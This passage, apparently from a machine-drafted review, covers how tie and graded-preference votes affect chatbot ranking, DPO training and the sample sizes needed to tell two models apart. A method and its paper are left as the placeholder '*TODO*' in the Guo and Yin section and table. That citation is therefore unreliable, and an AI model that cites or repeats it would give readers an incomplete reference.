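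The better tie model barely changed the ranking. Across the 30 statistical models that Ameli and colleagues tried, the rank correlation between any two rankings was at least 0.96. The better tie model also barely improved predictions of single votes. With ten factors, the average error on the votes used to fit the model fell by about 0.4%. That makes sense if draws depend more on the question than on the chatbots, as the Arena study of draws suggested.

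### Training on ties

Most experiments on training with ties use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO must treat one answer in every pair as the winner.

Chen and colleagues added ties to training data for translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding ties made ordinary DPO perform worse. With ties included, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they changed the original model less. In one translation test, the Rao-Kupper version also recognised 72% of new ties, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs.

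Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, tested a similar method on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Accuracy on new comparisons, Arena votes | No ties in training | 17% ties in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 76.8% | 78.5% |

The best result used ties, but it was only one percentage point above ordinary DPO without them. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 comparisons. If that is its size, one point is 15 comparisons and could easily be luck. On another dataset, whose ties came from GPT-4's scores, adding ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%. When Guo and colleagues graded the trained chatbots on MT-Bench, their Mistral model did best with no ties in the training data and their Llama model did best with 20%. TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, including both in which the training data had no ties, so some of its advantage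 must come from its different loss function rather than from the ties.

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no ties labeled by humans, which they name as their main limitation. They asked two language models to find ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One model found 847 and the other 3,553, so it seems that the threshold for a tie can differ greatly between models given identical instructions.

### How many votes it takes to find the better model

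The strongest argument against finer formats comes from evaluation, where researchers often want to know only which of two models is better. Lee argues that decisive votes are the best case for this purpose, because a tie does not favour either model. If the better model wins a share of 1/2 + δ of decisive votes, the number of votes needed is about

n = 2.63 / δ²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test.

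| Better model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,600 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 60% | 260 |
| 70% | 66 |

For half of the 34 well-sampled pairs of models on Arena, 26 votes would be enough. But in six pairs, the stronger model won at most 60% of decisive votes, and a typical pair among these would need about 500. On MT-Bench, the three closest of 15 pairs would typically need about 1,900. Lee concludes that many studies that find no difference had too few votes.

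Lee recommends first estimating δ with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In the paper's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the margin of error on 50 votes is 14 percentage points either way. A pilot of that size can reveal a large difference but gives little information about the size of a small one.

Lee also tested counting each tie as half a vote for each model. In one comparison, this shrank the margin from 13.3 to 10.5 points, which by the formula raises the number of votes needed from about 150 to 240. (The paper prints 186 and 300, which are in nearly the same ratio.) The formula overstates the number needed when ties are split, because it assumes that every vote is a win or a loss, and half votes vary less. After correcting for that, a study needs the same number of comparisons whether it drops ties or splits them. Ties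 don't count against either model, but they use up comparisons that could have produced a decisive vote.

The apparent conflict between this analysis and that of Liu, Pan and colleagues arises because they address different questions. Suppose one study of 1,000 comparisons ends with 600 wins for A and 400 for B, and another ends with 60 wins for A, 40 for B and 900 ties. A wins 60% of decisive votes in both. The ties can be ignored when deciding which model is better, but they matter a great deal when estimating how much users would gain by switching to A, because A's net advantage is 20 percentage points in the first study and only 2 in the second. A reward model has to learn the size of such differences on every pair of answers, so it can use ties that are unnecessary in a simple test of two models.

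Degrees of preference can also help identify the better model, though Lee does not consider this in detail. The ordered-category model gives a rough estimate of how much they help. Suppose the better model would win 55% of forced choices, and raters use ties and "much better" as often as in the last example.

| Format | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1,050 |
| Three-way | 910, including 730 decisive votes |
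| Five-point | 830 |

The tie button helps because it removes many of the votes that would have been close to guesses. The five-point scale helps a little more if the analysis gives "much better" about twice the weight of "slightly better". These gains assume that all raters use the same thresholds, and real gains would probably be smaller.

### The price of a finer vote

By the same figures, a five-point vote is worth the extra time in this model if it takes up to 27% longer than a forced choice, but only up to about 10% longer than a three-way vote. Deciding whether a preference is "slight" could easily take that much longer.

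Raters can also differ over what counts as "much better", which adds noise to every analysis that uses the labels as numbers. Researchers can correct for this by estimating each rater's thresholds, but only if each rater has judged many pairs. Unlike a binary vote, a finer scale also requires researchers to choose numerical values for the labels, or a model to estimate them, and another team might reasonably choose differently.

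Many practitioners prefer binary labels for such reasons. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), written for engineers who check the output of AI products, argues that people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4, that they choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and that pass/fail decisions are faster. It discusses ratings of single answers, but most of its arguments also apply to comparisons. HelpSteer2-Preference left out the tie option partly because annotators could use it to avoid hard decisions.

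hamel.dev also claims that rating scales need larger samples to detect a difference. That is usually the wrong way round. If people use a scale consistently, reducing it to pass or fail discards information, so the binary version needs more ratings. The claim can be true when people use the scale so inconsistently that the extra detail is mostly noise.

The page's alternative is to split a vague rating into several binary checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in an answer. The total still ranges from 0 to 5, but each point stands for one fact. This works well when the developer knows what a good answer must contain. It is harder to do for a poem or advice, where people often can't list in advance what would make them prefer one answer to another.

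### How much is a "slightly better" vote worth?

A developer who already has five-point votes must decide whether to keep the slight ones. The three-day repeat test offers a rough way to compare them with strong votes. Consistency was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. If we treat every repeat as a choice between two answers, a strong vote gives about 0.17 bits of information about the person's next vote, and a slight vote about 0.02. By that measure, a slight vote is an eighth as informative and seems hardly worth keeping.

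But the second vote is as noisy as the first, and a developer wants to learn the person's lasting preference, not predict another vote. If the two votes are equally likely to be wrong and their errors are independent, 73.9% consistency for strong votes means that each one matches the lasting preference about 85% of the time, and 58.6% for slight votes means about 71%. A strong vote then gives about 0.38 bits of information about that preference and a slight vote about 0.13, or a third as much. Discarding the 29 slight votes in the test would lose about 17% of the information, so a developer would do better to keep them and give them less weight.

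These values are only illustrative because they come from 75 votes by ten people. The margin of error on the slight votes is so wide that they could be worthless or as informative as the strong ones.
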